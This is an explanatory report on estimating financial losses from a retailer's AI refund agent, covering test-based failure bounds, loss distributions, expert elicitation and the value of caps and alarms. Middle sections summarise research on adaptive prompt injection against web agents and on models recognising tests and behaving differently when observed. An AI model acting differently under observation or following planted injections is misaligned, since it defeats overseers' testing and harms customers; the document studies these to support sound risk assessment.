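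One of those experiments used a gridworld, a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the rest had none. A test set of 96 layouts therefore had about an 87% chance of containing no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three layouts with traps on average. The risk score was regret, which is how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with ordinary training, which only improves the agent's results. They also tried calibration, which corrects the forecast using its errors on the training tasks.

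| Training | Reduction in squared forecast error | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 times |
| Ordinary training for better results | 15 times | 26 times |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14 times | 52 times |

Without calibration, the new method was no better than ordinary training. With calibration, it reduced the squared error 52-fold, twice as much as ordinary training did, so its forecasts missed by about a seventh as much as before. It also cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

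In the main password experiment, the method cut the squared error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training and calibration, alone or together, cut it less than 6-fold. The researchers also checked that the model had not just learned to reveal the password later in its replies. Among 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none.

The gains were smaller on prompts from real users. On toxic prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, the original forecast underestimated how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models tested. In earlier runs on these prompts, the training had ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

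Few deployers could use the method themselves, because many buy access to a model they cannot retrain. The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The training also needs scores for thousands of tasks, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful to someone who has to make many forecasts from small test sets.

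### Requests that the tests did not include

The 3/n bound and the extrapolated line both assume that the tests come from the same population as the real work. Even when they do, the tests can miss a rare kind of request by chance. If one request in 3,000 is of some unusual kind, the agent would meet it about 67 times a year, but there is a 37% chance that none of the retailer's 3,000 tests includes it.

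The problem is worse when the tests come from a different population than the real requests. In another version of the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test sets only from the mildest kind of attack, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two populations can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme cases. A deployer therefore cannot rule out this problem by checking that its typical test resembles a typical request.

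Testers usually deal with this by drawing cases from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, though they note that such sets don't account for later changes. The retailer has records of past refund requests, but customers wrote those to human staff and may write differently once they know software is deciding. The retailer can also list unusual situations, such as a product recall or a payment in a foreign currency, and test each one separately. A trial release may reveal kinds of request that nobody thought to list.

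### Attackers who adapt

Attackers choose what to send an agent, so the success rate of attacks in a test depends on how hard the testers tried. Much of the evidence concerns prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites and tested them on web-browsing agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After the researchers revised the failed ones based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to an average of 78.79% across the agents, with a high of 95.41%.

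Some of that increase may come from repetition alone. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

Testers now use AI models to write and revise attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared attacking models of different ability and found that agents resisted less often as the attacker became more capable. A measured attack success rate therefore applies only to the agent and attacker tested. The deployer has to repeat the test when better attacking models appear, and should record which attacker it used and how many attempts it allowed.

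Some testers invite the public to attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large competition with 41 scenarios. The organisers turned successful attacks into a reusable set of tests. Most of those attacks were made against weaker models, because few succeeded against the stronger ones. A strong agent could therefore pass the tests without facing many attacks designed for it.

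The retailer has to test the refund agent while it is handling refunds, not just test whether it can spot an injection. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while carrying out a task.

Even a careful test does not show how many attackers will come, so the retailer may have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the number. Successful attacks are also not independent of one another, because anyone who finds a message that gets a false refund can send it again and tell others. The retailer should therefore estimate losses from attacks separately from losses from ordinary mistakes. The payment cap and the other limits from the worst-case analysis hold however skilled the attacker is, as long as the payment system enforces them.

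### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is in a test. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench*, a set of 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

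A model that can recognise a test when asked might not notice one during its work, or might notice and behave no differently. The evidence on whether noticing a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Those studies show only a correlation, but the paper also cites an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered a model's internal signal that it was in a test, which changed its willingness to carry out harmful requests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of such effects varied between models.

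Other findings, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), suggest that the problem is limited. Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it believes it is being observed. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

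A deployer therefore cannot correct its test results by a standard amount, or even assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it works out that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Testers check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers examine its internal signals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add optional labels to its code only during tests.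 The labels let researchers see when the model has recognised a test, even if its written reasoning never mentions one. When the researchers shifted the model's internal signals towards those of real use, it used the labels less.

Deployers that buy access to a model usually cannot examine its internal signals, but they can try to make their tests hard to recognise. Li and colleagues recommend that testers measure how easily models can identify a test and report this alongside the result. The retailer could copy real requests, including spelling mistakes, and give the agent the same tools and order records it will have in use. It could then ask the model to pick out the tests from a mix of test and real sessions, and change whatever gives them away. If the model can still tell them apart, the retailer should record this next to the 0.1% bound to warn anyone using the figure that it may not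 hold for real customers.

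## Turning frequencies and sizes into a distribution of losses

A deployer lists the ways its agent could cause a loss and estimates how often each will happen in a year and how much each occurrence will cost. It can then work out the probability of each possible yearly total, which gives it a loss distribution. From this distribution it calculates the expected loss, the value at risk and the expected shortfall.

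### The refund agent's loss table

The retailer has identified three ways the refund agent could lose money if it has neither the $500 cap nor the 5-minute alarm.

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | Certain | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| A misread refund rule, applied for weeks | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| A runaway payment run | 0.5% | $24,000,000 | $120,000 |
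| Total | | | $184,000 |

Ordinary errors are false refunds in single sessions. At a per-step hazard of one in 10,000, the agent makes about 200 a year. The average false refund is $150 and the retailer recovers a fifth of it, so each error costs $120 on average. The number of errors usually varies by only about 14 from year to year, which changes the annual loss by about $1,700, so the retailer can treat that loss as fixed.

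The misread rule is one mistake repeated across many sessions. For example, the agent might refund the full price of sale items and overpay 50 customers a day by $100 each for 40 days.

The runaway payment run is the worst case from the earlier analysis, 1,200 transfers of $20,000 each, or $24 million in total. Someone might stop a real run sooner, so this is the maximum the payments could cost rather than the most likely amount.

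If the misread rule and the runaway run are independent, there are four kinds of year:

| What happens besides ordinary errors | Probability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.995 = 79.6% | $24,000 |
| Misread rule | 0.2 × 0.995 = 19.9% | $224,000 |
| Runaway run | 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.4% | $24,024,000 |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.1% | $24,224,000 |

The loss exceeds $224,000 in only 0.5% of years, so the value at risk at 1% is $224,000. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.5% with a runaway run and another 0.5% in which the agent only misreads a rule. The expected shortfall is therefore

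(0.004 × $24,024,000 + 0.001 × $24,224,000 + 0.005 × $224,000) ÷ 0.01 = $12,144,000.

The value at risk does not reflect the runaway run. If the retailer deleted that row from its table, the value at risk would still be $224,000, while the expected shortfall would fall from about $12.1 million to $224,000. The value at risk is also unstable. If the chance of a runaway run rose from 0.5% to just over 1%, the value at risk would jump from $224,000 to $24 million, because that chance would then exceed the 1% cutoff, while the expected shortfall would roughly double.

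The expected loss includes the runaway run but makes it look manageable. The agent saves the retailer $900,000 a year, so after an expected loss of $184,000, the retailer would still be $716,000 ahead in an average year. The expected shortfall, by contrast, equals more than 13 years of savings.

### Simulating the year

With ten events that either happen or don't, there would be 1,024 kinds of year, and more if the losses could vary in size. Analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many possible years at random:

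1. For each event, draw the number of times it happens in the year.
2. Draw a size for each occurrence.
3. Add up the losses.
4. Repeat for many years and sort the totals from smallest to largest.

The analyst can then read the same three measures from the sorted totals.

Banks use this method, called the loss distribution approach, for losses from fraud and system failures. Nagaraj and Lee consider it a better fit for AI agents than credit models, because harmful actions by agents are rare and severe and have no stable base rate.

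In symbols, the yearly loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events in the year and each Z is the size of one loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the simplest version, in which N follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution applies when events occur independently at a constant average rate.

In the retailer's hand calculation, the agent could misread a rule at most once a year. A Poisson distribution with the same 20% chance of at least one misreading also gives a 2.1% chance of two or more. This raises the value at risk from $224,000 to $424,000. The expected shortfall rises by only about 1%, to $12.3 million, because nearly all of it comes from the runaway run.

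The size of the runaway loss matters much more. Suppose someone is equally likely to stop the payments at any moment during the 40 minutes. The average runaway loss is then $12 million, the expected loss falls to $124,000, and the expected shortfall falls to about $6.1 million. The retailer would need a reason to believe that someone might notice early, such as an employee who watches the account, before relying on these lower figures.

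A simulation also needs enough years to include the rare events. About 50 of every 10,000 simulated years will include a runaway run, but that count typically varies by about 7 between simulations, which moves the expected shortfall by about $1.7 million. With a million simulated years, the variation in the shortfall shrinks to about $170,000. Kovrr's *Quantifying the Risk of Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk-modelling software, recommends tens of thousands of simulated trials for each scenario, which is still on the low side for an event as rare as the runaway run. More trials reduce only the sampling error. If the simulation assumes a 0.5% chance of a runaway run and the true chance is 2%, its estimate will still be wrong after a million simulated years.

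### Why multiplying averages fails

The refund agent's expected loss would still be $184,000 even if the misread rule and the runaway run tended to happen in the same year, because expected losses from separate events add up whether or not the events are independent. Independence does matter when an analyst multiplies averages together, as many risk formulas require.

One such formula is the one that Nagaraj and Lee adapted from bank lending:

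expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

The probability of harmful action comes from the per-step hazard and the number of consequential actions. Severity allows for harm that someone repairs:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability),

Recoverability is the chance that someone notices the harm in time and can undo it. The blast radius includes permissions the agent does not normally use but an attacker could activate. Banks similarly count part of a borrower's unused credit, because a borrower in trouble may draw on it before defaulting.

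The refund agent has about a 0.1% chance per session of making an ordinary error that causes harm. Each error affects one payment and causes a $150 loss, of which 20% is recoverable, so the severity is $120. The expected harm is 0.001 × $120 × 1, or $0.12 per session, which comes to $24,000 over 200,000 sessions.

The formula works here because the retailer has applied it to one kind of session. It fails if an analyst averages each factor over ordinary and attacked sessions and then multiplies the averages. Suppose a different agent pays suppliers' invoices, and attackers reach 1% of its sessions:

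| | Ordinary sessions (99%) | Attacked sessions (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Severity for each account | $100 | $200 | $101 |
| Accounts affected | 1 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Expected loss per session | $1 | $400 | $4.99 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.0149 × $101 × 1.03, or $1.55. The true expected loss is $4.99, more than three times as much. The attack is so rare that it barely changes the average severity and blast radius, but when it happens, all three factors are high at once. Attacked sessions account for 80% of the expected loss.

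Banks call this wrong-way risk when, in their lending and trading, the amount at stake grows just as the other party becomes less likely to pay. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the problem is worse with AI agents because an attacker has reasons to raise every factor. The attacker makes the agent take harmful actions, suppresses the logs that would reveal them, and uses the agent's permissions to reach other systems.

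The earlier hazard figures came from a simulation of 500,000 sessions of an invented customer-service agent. In that simulation, an attack raises the hazard, cuts recoverability from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. It also makes irreversible transfers, which have a median size of $80,000, much more likely.

| Financial loss per session | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss if the factors are treated as independent | $838 |
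| True expected loss | $1,775 |
| Value at risk at 1% | $16,764 |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | About $166,000 |
| Loss exceeded in 0.1% of sessions | $373,084 |

Multiplying the averages underestimated the expected loss by more than half. The worst 1% of sessions account for more than 90% of the true expected loss. Attacks triggered the losses in 98% of those sessions, even though they occur in only 3% of all sessions.

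The choice of measure could also have changed the decision to deploy this agent. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on the tail loss and strengthened two safeguards, human review and the ability to reverse actions. The value at risk eventually fell below the limit, but the expected shortfall never did, because some irreversible transfers still got through.

The simulation's parameters are illustrative. At the refund agent's volume, $1,775 per session would be $355 million a year. The size of the understatement also depends on the chosen numbers, and is 2.1 times here and 3.2 times in the invoice example. But if an attack raises all three factors, the error is always an understatement.

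An analyst can avoid the error by calculating the loss separately for ordinary and attacked sessions and weighting each result by how often that kind of session occurs. A simulation should first draw whether an attack occurs, then draw the other factors from the figures for that kind of session. The same applies to any other shared cause, such as a faulty update that makes the agent err more often and disables the logs. An attack or an update can also affect many agents at once, which requires a separate calculation.

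### Breaking an unknown frequency into parts

The retailer has no record of runaway payment runs, so it can't calculate the 0.5% from past cases. One way to estimate such a number is to split it into parts that are easier to estimate or test.

Information-security teams often do this with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which divides risk into the frequency of losses and their size. The frequency is the number of times a year that something threatens the system, multiplied by the probability that the threat leads to a loss. The size consists of primary losses, which come directly from the event, and secondary losses, which come from other people's reactions to it, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Analysts usually enter a range for each part and combine the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation.

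Suppose a runaway payment run can start only when the connection to the payment system drops and the agent, getting no confirmation, keeps resending the payments. According to the retailer's logs, the connection drops twice a year. If the agent responds this way to one drop in 400, the yearly chance of a runaway run is 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5%.

The retailer still has to check the one-in-400 figure, but it can now do so directly by simulating dropouts. If the agent handles 1,200 simulated dropouts without a runaway run, the 95% upper bound on the probability is 3 ÷ 1,200, or one in 400. The retailer would need about 120 million clean tests to establish the same yearly figure from ordinary refund requests, because a 0.5% yearly chance spread over 200,000 sessions is one in 40 million per session.

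The calculation leaves out every other way a runaway run could start. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses this drawback of splitting a scenario into small steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but they are bound to miss some routes that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, in which case their combined answers may not describe a coherent event. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and do not split a step at all if data already exist on how often it succeeds as a whole.

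The retailer's table counts only money paid out, so it omits other losses that FAIR includes. After a runaway run, the retailer would also have to pay investigators and perhaps lawyers, and it might lose customers. Kovrr says that lawsuits and settlements are often the largest single item once a model includes extreme losses, but gives no figures. It also warns that public reports mostly cover severe and well-known incidents. A retailer that used such reports to estimate its typical loss would probably set it too high.

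Some harm is difficult to express in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee keep financial loss, exposed data and broken rules as separate quantities with separate limits. They argue that a fixed exchange rate between customer records and dollars only hides a value judgement. The retailer could follow them by simulating the number of exposed records alongside the financial loss and setting a limit for each. If it prefers a single figure, it should state the dollar value it assumed for each exposed record.

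### Asking experts for numbers

When neither records nor tests can supply a number, the deployer has to ask people who know the systems. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for doing this without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the answer. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
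2. The experts compare and discuss their estimates.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, again alone.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates.

Under the protocol, each expert gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Experts tend to be overconfident when asked for a range with a fixed confidence, such as 90%. Letting them state their own confidence reduces this overconfidence.

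The best guess is usually the value that the expert thinks most likely, which may be well below the average. Suppose an expert on the retailer's staff says that a misread rule would most likely cost $150,000, with a lowest value of $50,000 and a highest value of $550,000. Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution to estimates of this kind. If those extremes are the absolute limits, the average is

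(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6 = ($50,000 + $600,000 + $550,000) ÷ 6 = $200,000.

The retailer would underestimate the average cost by a quarter if it used the most likely value.

How the answers are combined can matter even more. Suppose five people put the yearly chance of a runaway run at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 1.7%. The middle answer, 0.2%, would add $48,000 to the expected loss, while the average, 0.5%, would add $120,000. If each person is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct chance to use for next year. Murray and colleagues do something equivalent in their simulation. For each trial, they pick one expert at random and use all of that expert's answers.

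In this example, one person's estimate accounts for more than two-thirds of the average. The retailer should find out why it differs from the others. That person may have misunderstood the question, or may have seen the payment system fail in a way that nobody else knows about.

Experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the inputs, not how much losses vary from year to year. If the retailer drew only the chance of a runaway run from the five answers and calculated the expected loss each time, its results would range from $88,000 to $472,000. All of these are far below $24 million because each is an average over good and bad years. To find the tail loss, the simulation has to draw a value for the chance and then draw whether a runaway run happens that year.

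Murray and colleagues sample only the inputs, to keep their method simple. They acknowledge that it probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events dominate, and recommend modelling tail risks separately. The retailer does this by giving the runaway run its own row in the loss table.

### A six-step method and what it found

Murray and colleagues designed their method for harm that people might do with the help of AI models, such as cyberattacks:

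1. Choose a representative set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements that indicate how capable an AI model is, such as its scores on standard tests.
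5. Ask experts how the numbers in step 2 would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. An attack whose three steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% has a 6% chance of succeeding.

A deployer could adapt the method to failures of its own agent. In the third step, it would instead estimate the losses that its human staff already cause. If the retailer's staff currently make $30,000 of mistaken refunds a year, the agent's $24,000 of ordinary errors would be a $6,000 improvement. The retailer would have to check that its $900,000 saving did not already include this $6,000, to avoid counting it twice.

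*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts had time for only one scenario, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock the data of a small or medium-sized business and demand payment. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five invented security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

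In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of late 2025 than when they used no AI. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, who send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had said AI tools might mislead such attackers or slow them down.

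Part of that decrease probably came from the shape of the language model's ranges. For attacks without AI, the ranges were wide, with a long tail of high values that raised the average. For attacks with AI, they were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average even if the best guess hardly changed. A deployer could make the same mistake by asking one person to estimate the risk before a safeguard is added and another to estimate it afterwards. If the second person gives narrower ranges, the safeguard will appear to reduce the loss even if it does nothing.

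Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimates of the total added risk were in some cases ten or more times higher than the model's. Only the model made estimates for the other eight scenarios, so those figures may all be too low.

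The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate only a third as large. A deployer should therefore check for such slips before combining answers, and spend most of the discussion on the sizes of losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can point to the estimates they dispute.

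### From written scenarios to loss estimates

All of these methods start from a list of events, so the calculated loss leaves out any event missing from the list. Carpenter and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, because many of the possible events have never happened and nobody has yet thought of them. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates into summary figures, and all three groups would repeat the process regularly.

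The model for this approach is an exercise that insurers in the United States already carry out. The government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gives them a fictional attack. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the material about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' injuries. No such attack has happened, but the details allow each insurer to look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers in the affected area.

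A retailer could write a scenario for its refund agent in the same way. The connection to the payment system drops at 2 a.m. on the Saturday before Christmas. The agent starts repeating payments, and the only employee who can switch off its credential is on a flight. The finance team can estimate how much money would be in the account at that time of year, how many payments the bank could recall on a weekend, and which suppliers would go unpaid. These estimates might change the $24 million in the loss table. With nobody available to switch off the credential, the payments could continue for much longer than 40 minutes, until the account is empty.

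A detailed story may also seem more likely than it is. Every added detail makes the exact event less probable, and the chance of a runaway run on that particular Saturday, with that employee on a flight, is close to zero. The retailer should use the story to estimate the cost of a runaway run, but the probability in the loss table has to cover every runaway run, at any time and from any cause.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. Writers who also set the probabilities might leave out events they expected to dismiss, or exaggerate the chance of the ones they had worked hardest on. They also argue that the process can correct excessive fear, because an underwriter who follows a disaster step by step may find that it depends on several unlikely events. A small retailer could ask its customer-service and payments staff, who know how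 refunds go wrong, to write the scenarios, and ask its insurance broker or an outside accountant to estimate them.

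## Choosing which safeguards to pay for

A deployer can value a safeguard by recalculating its loss table as if the safeguard were in place. The fall in expected loss is the amount the safeguard saves in an average year, and the fall in expected shortfall is the amount it saves in the worst years. A deployer may choose different safeguards depending on which measure it uses.

### What each safeguard changes

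Most safeguards lower one of the three factors of expected harm (frequency, severity or blast radius), while a preventive control removes the action altogether.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the action | Frequency | Staff check a refund before the agent sends it |
| Rollback or a faster alarm | Severity | Staff recall a mistaken payment |
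| Cap or narrower credential | Blast radius | No transfer can exceed $500 |
| Preventive control | Whether the action is possible | The payment system refuses to pay any account that did not pay for the order |

Some safeguards belong in two rows. The $500 cap reduces the damage from a series of transfers and also prevents any single transfer above $500. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, instead groups safeguards by whether they block an attack, detect it, contain it, repair the system or support the response afterwards. That grouping helps to spot gaps, but calculating losses requires knowing which factor each safeguard changes.

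As with the refund agent's ceiling, two safeguards against the same loss save less together than the sum of their separate savings. Ordinary errors cost $24,000 a year. Halving their frequency saves $12,000, and then halving their severity saves only another $6,000. Adding more of the same safeguard also brings diminishing returns. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an extra unit of review capacity cut the value at risk by $4,056 when there was almost no review, but by only $589 when there was already a lot.

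A faster alarm improves only one part of recoverability, the chance that someone notices the harm in time, so it doesn't increase recovery when nobody can undo the action. The retailer recovers a fifth of the money it loses to false refunds. Suppose it notices 40% of them in time and recovers half the money from those. If it noticed 80%, it would recover two-fifths of the total, and ordinary errors would cost $18,000 instead of $24,000.

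Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. Even fewer systems can reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that rollback is demanding because it requires a saved earlier state and an action to reverse each step already taken. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a file or record before an agent changes or deletes it, which works for data that the deployer controls. For irreversible actions outside the deployer's systems, it recommends human approval beforehand.

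### Buying the refund agent's cap and alarm

Suppose the retailer's $500 cap costs $40,000 a year, mostly for staff to handle larger refunds, and its 5-minute alarm costs $10,000, including pay for someone to answer it. With both in place, a runaway payment run can cost at most $75,000 instead of $24 million. The expected loss is then

$24,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.005 × $75,000 = $64,375.

The worst 1% of years now consists of the 0.1% with both a misread rule and a runaway run, and another 0.9% with only a misread rule. The expected shortfall is

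(0.001 × $299,000 + 0.009 × $224,000) ÷ 0.01 = $231,500.

The two safeguards together cost the retailer $50,000 a year and reduce its expected loss by about $120,000, so they pay for themselves. The retailer should also calculate how much each would reduce the loss on its own.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $184,000 | $184,000 | $12,144,000 |
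| Alarm | $10,000 | $79,000 | $89,000 | $1,644,000 |
| Cap | $40,000 | $67,000 | $107,000 | $444,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $64,375 | $114,375 | $231,500 |

With the alarm but no cap, the expected shortfall is over $1.6 million, nearly two years of the agent's savings. A retailer that considered only averages would still buy just the alarm, because adding the cap costs $40,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $14,625.

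The comparison also depends on the 0.5% chance of a runaway run. With the alarm in place, the cap saves more than it costs on average if that chance is above about 1.4%. One of the five estimates in the earlier example was 1.7%.

Each safeguard also limits the damage when the other fails. If nobody answers the alarm one time in ten, the expected shortfall rises by about $1 million without the cap, but by only about $21,000 with it. If staff lift the cap to clear a backlog and leave it off for 1% of the year, the expected shortfall rises by $117,000 without the alarm and by about $14,000 with it.

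Neither safeguard does anything about a misread refund rule, which now accounts for $40,000 of the remaining $64,375 and most of the expected shortfall. The retailer should spend any further money on finding misread rules sooner.

Preventive controls also need upkeep. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this problem with sandboxes, isolated environments in which a coding agent can do little damage. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. The retailer's equivalent is the staff time it spends on larger refunds, which will grow if more customers ask for them.

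### Why a reserve cannot replace safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of the capital banks hold to absorb large losses. Capital works because a bank's losses are all in money, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and later income can make up for an earlier loss. An agent may also cause non-monetary harm, such as exposing records or breaking rules. Safeguards for agents are not interchangeable either, because time set aside for reviewing payments cannot restore a deleted database. Some harm is also irreversible, so no reserve can repair it.

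The last point applies less to the deployer's own money. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can get back as irreversible, but a deployer with enough cash can still absorb the loss, as a bank absorbs a bad loan. The refund agent's runaway payments are a loss of this kind. A reserve could cover them, but it would be very expensive.

Without safeguards, the retailer would need a reserve of $11,960,000 to cover the expected shortfall beyond the $184,000 it already expects to lose. If it could otherwise earn 8% on that money, the reserve would cost about $957,000 a year, more than the agent saves. It would also cover only half of a runaway run, because the expected shortfall averages years that lose $24 million with much milder ones. With the cap and alarm, a reserve calculated the same way would be $167,125 and cost about $13,000 a year. The retailer can reasonably use a reserve for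 the losses that remain after buying the safeguards.

Reserves are least useful for harm to people or to irreplaceable things. Cook and Graham (1977) found in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* that a rational, cautious person will typically not fully insure irreplaceable things, such as family photographs, good health or the life of a child, even at a fair price.

Insurance moves money from the situation in which the owner keeps the thing to the one in which the owner loses it. The best amount to move is the amount at which an extra dollar would be equally useful in both situations:

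U′(money if lost, thing lost) = U′(money if kept, thing kept),

where U is the owner's satisfaction and U′ is the satisfaction gained from one more dollar. For something replaceable, this means full insurance, because the payout buys another one. For something irreplaceable, the owner is usually still worse off after the payout, but more money would not help enough to justify a higher premium. The result holds if people would pay more to keep the thing as they became richer, which Cook and Graham believe is true of most irreplaceable things.

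Cook and Graham describe a household that insures each member only for the income that person brings in, minus what the person costs, plus funeral expenses. It would therefore buy no life insurance on a young child, although the parents might give up nearly everything to keep the child safe. Cook and Graham place the value of protection between what an owner would pay to prevent a loss and what the owner would need as full compensation for it. The owner can buy far less insurance than that.

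A deployer would make the same mistake if it valued safeguards by the cash it would need after a failure. Suppose an archive's agent could delete the only recording of an interview. The archive could not buy another copy, so it might need almost no cash afterwards, but a safeguard that protects the recording could still be very valuable. Similarly, if the retailer limits how many customer records can be exposed, only a safeguard can keep it within that limit.

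### When only prevention can meet the limit

Nagaraj and Lee's proof that monitoring and repair cannot bring some irreversible losses within a tail limit rests on a simple bound. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least θ and has probability p, and that neither detection nor rollback affects it. Then

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p ÷ (1 − τ)),

where τ is the share of outcomes that the expected shortfall leaves out. For the worst 1%, τ is 0.99.

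The proof takes three steps:

1. The total loss is at least θ whenever the event happens, and at least zero otherwise.
2. If p is less than 1 − τ, the event makes up a share p ÷ (1 − τ) of the worst outcomes. If p is larger, it makes up all of them.
3. The average over the worst outcomes is therefore at least θ multiplied by that share, even if the deployer has eliminated every other loss.

For the refund agent without a cap or alarm, θ is $24 million and p is 0.5% a year, so the bound is $24,000,000 × 0.005 ÷ 0.01, or $12 million. The full expected shortfall was $12,144,000, so eliminating every ordinary error and misread rule would reduce it by only $144,000.

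The deployer can use this bound before pricing any safeguards. To meet a limit of $500,000, the retailer would need the yearly chance of a runaway run to be below $500,000 × 0.01 ÷ $24,000,000, or about once in 4,800 years. The lowest of the five estimates was once in 1,000 years, which gives a bound of $2.4 million. The estimates differed by a factor of 17, but on any of them the retailer has to limit the payments themselves.

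The retailer's alarm is a form of detection, yet it reduces the maximum loss from $24 million to $3 million because a runaway run consists of 1,200 separate transfers. Transfers that have gone out can't be undone, but the alarm lets someone stop the rest. With the alarm, θ is $3 million and the bound falls to $1.5 million. The theorem applies in full to a single action that does all the damage at once, such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. A deployer should therefore check whether a loss happens all at once before concluding that detection is useless against it.

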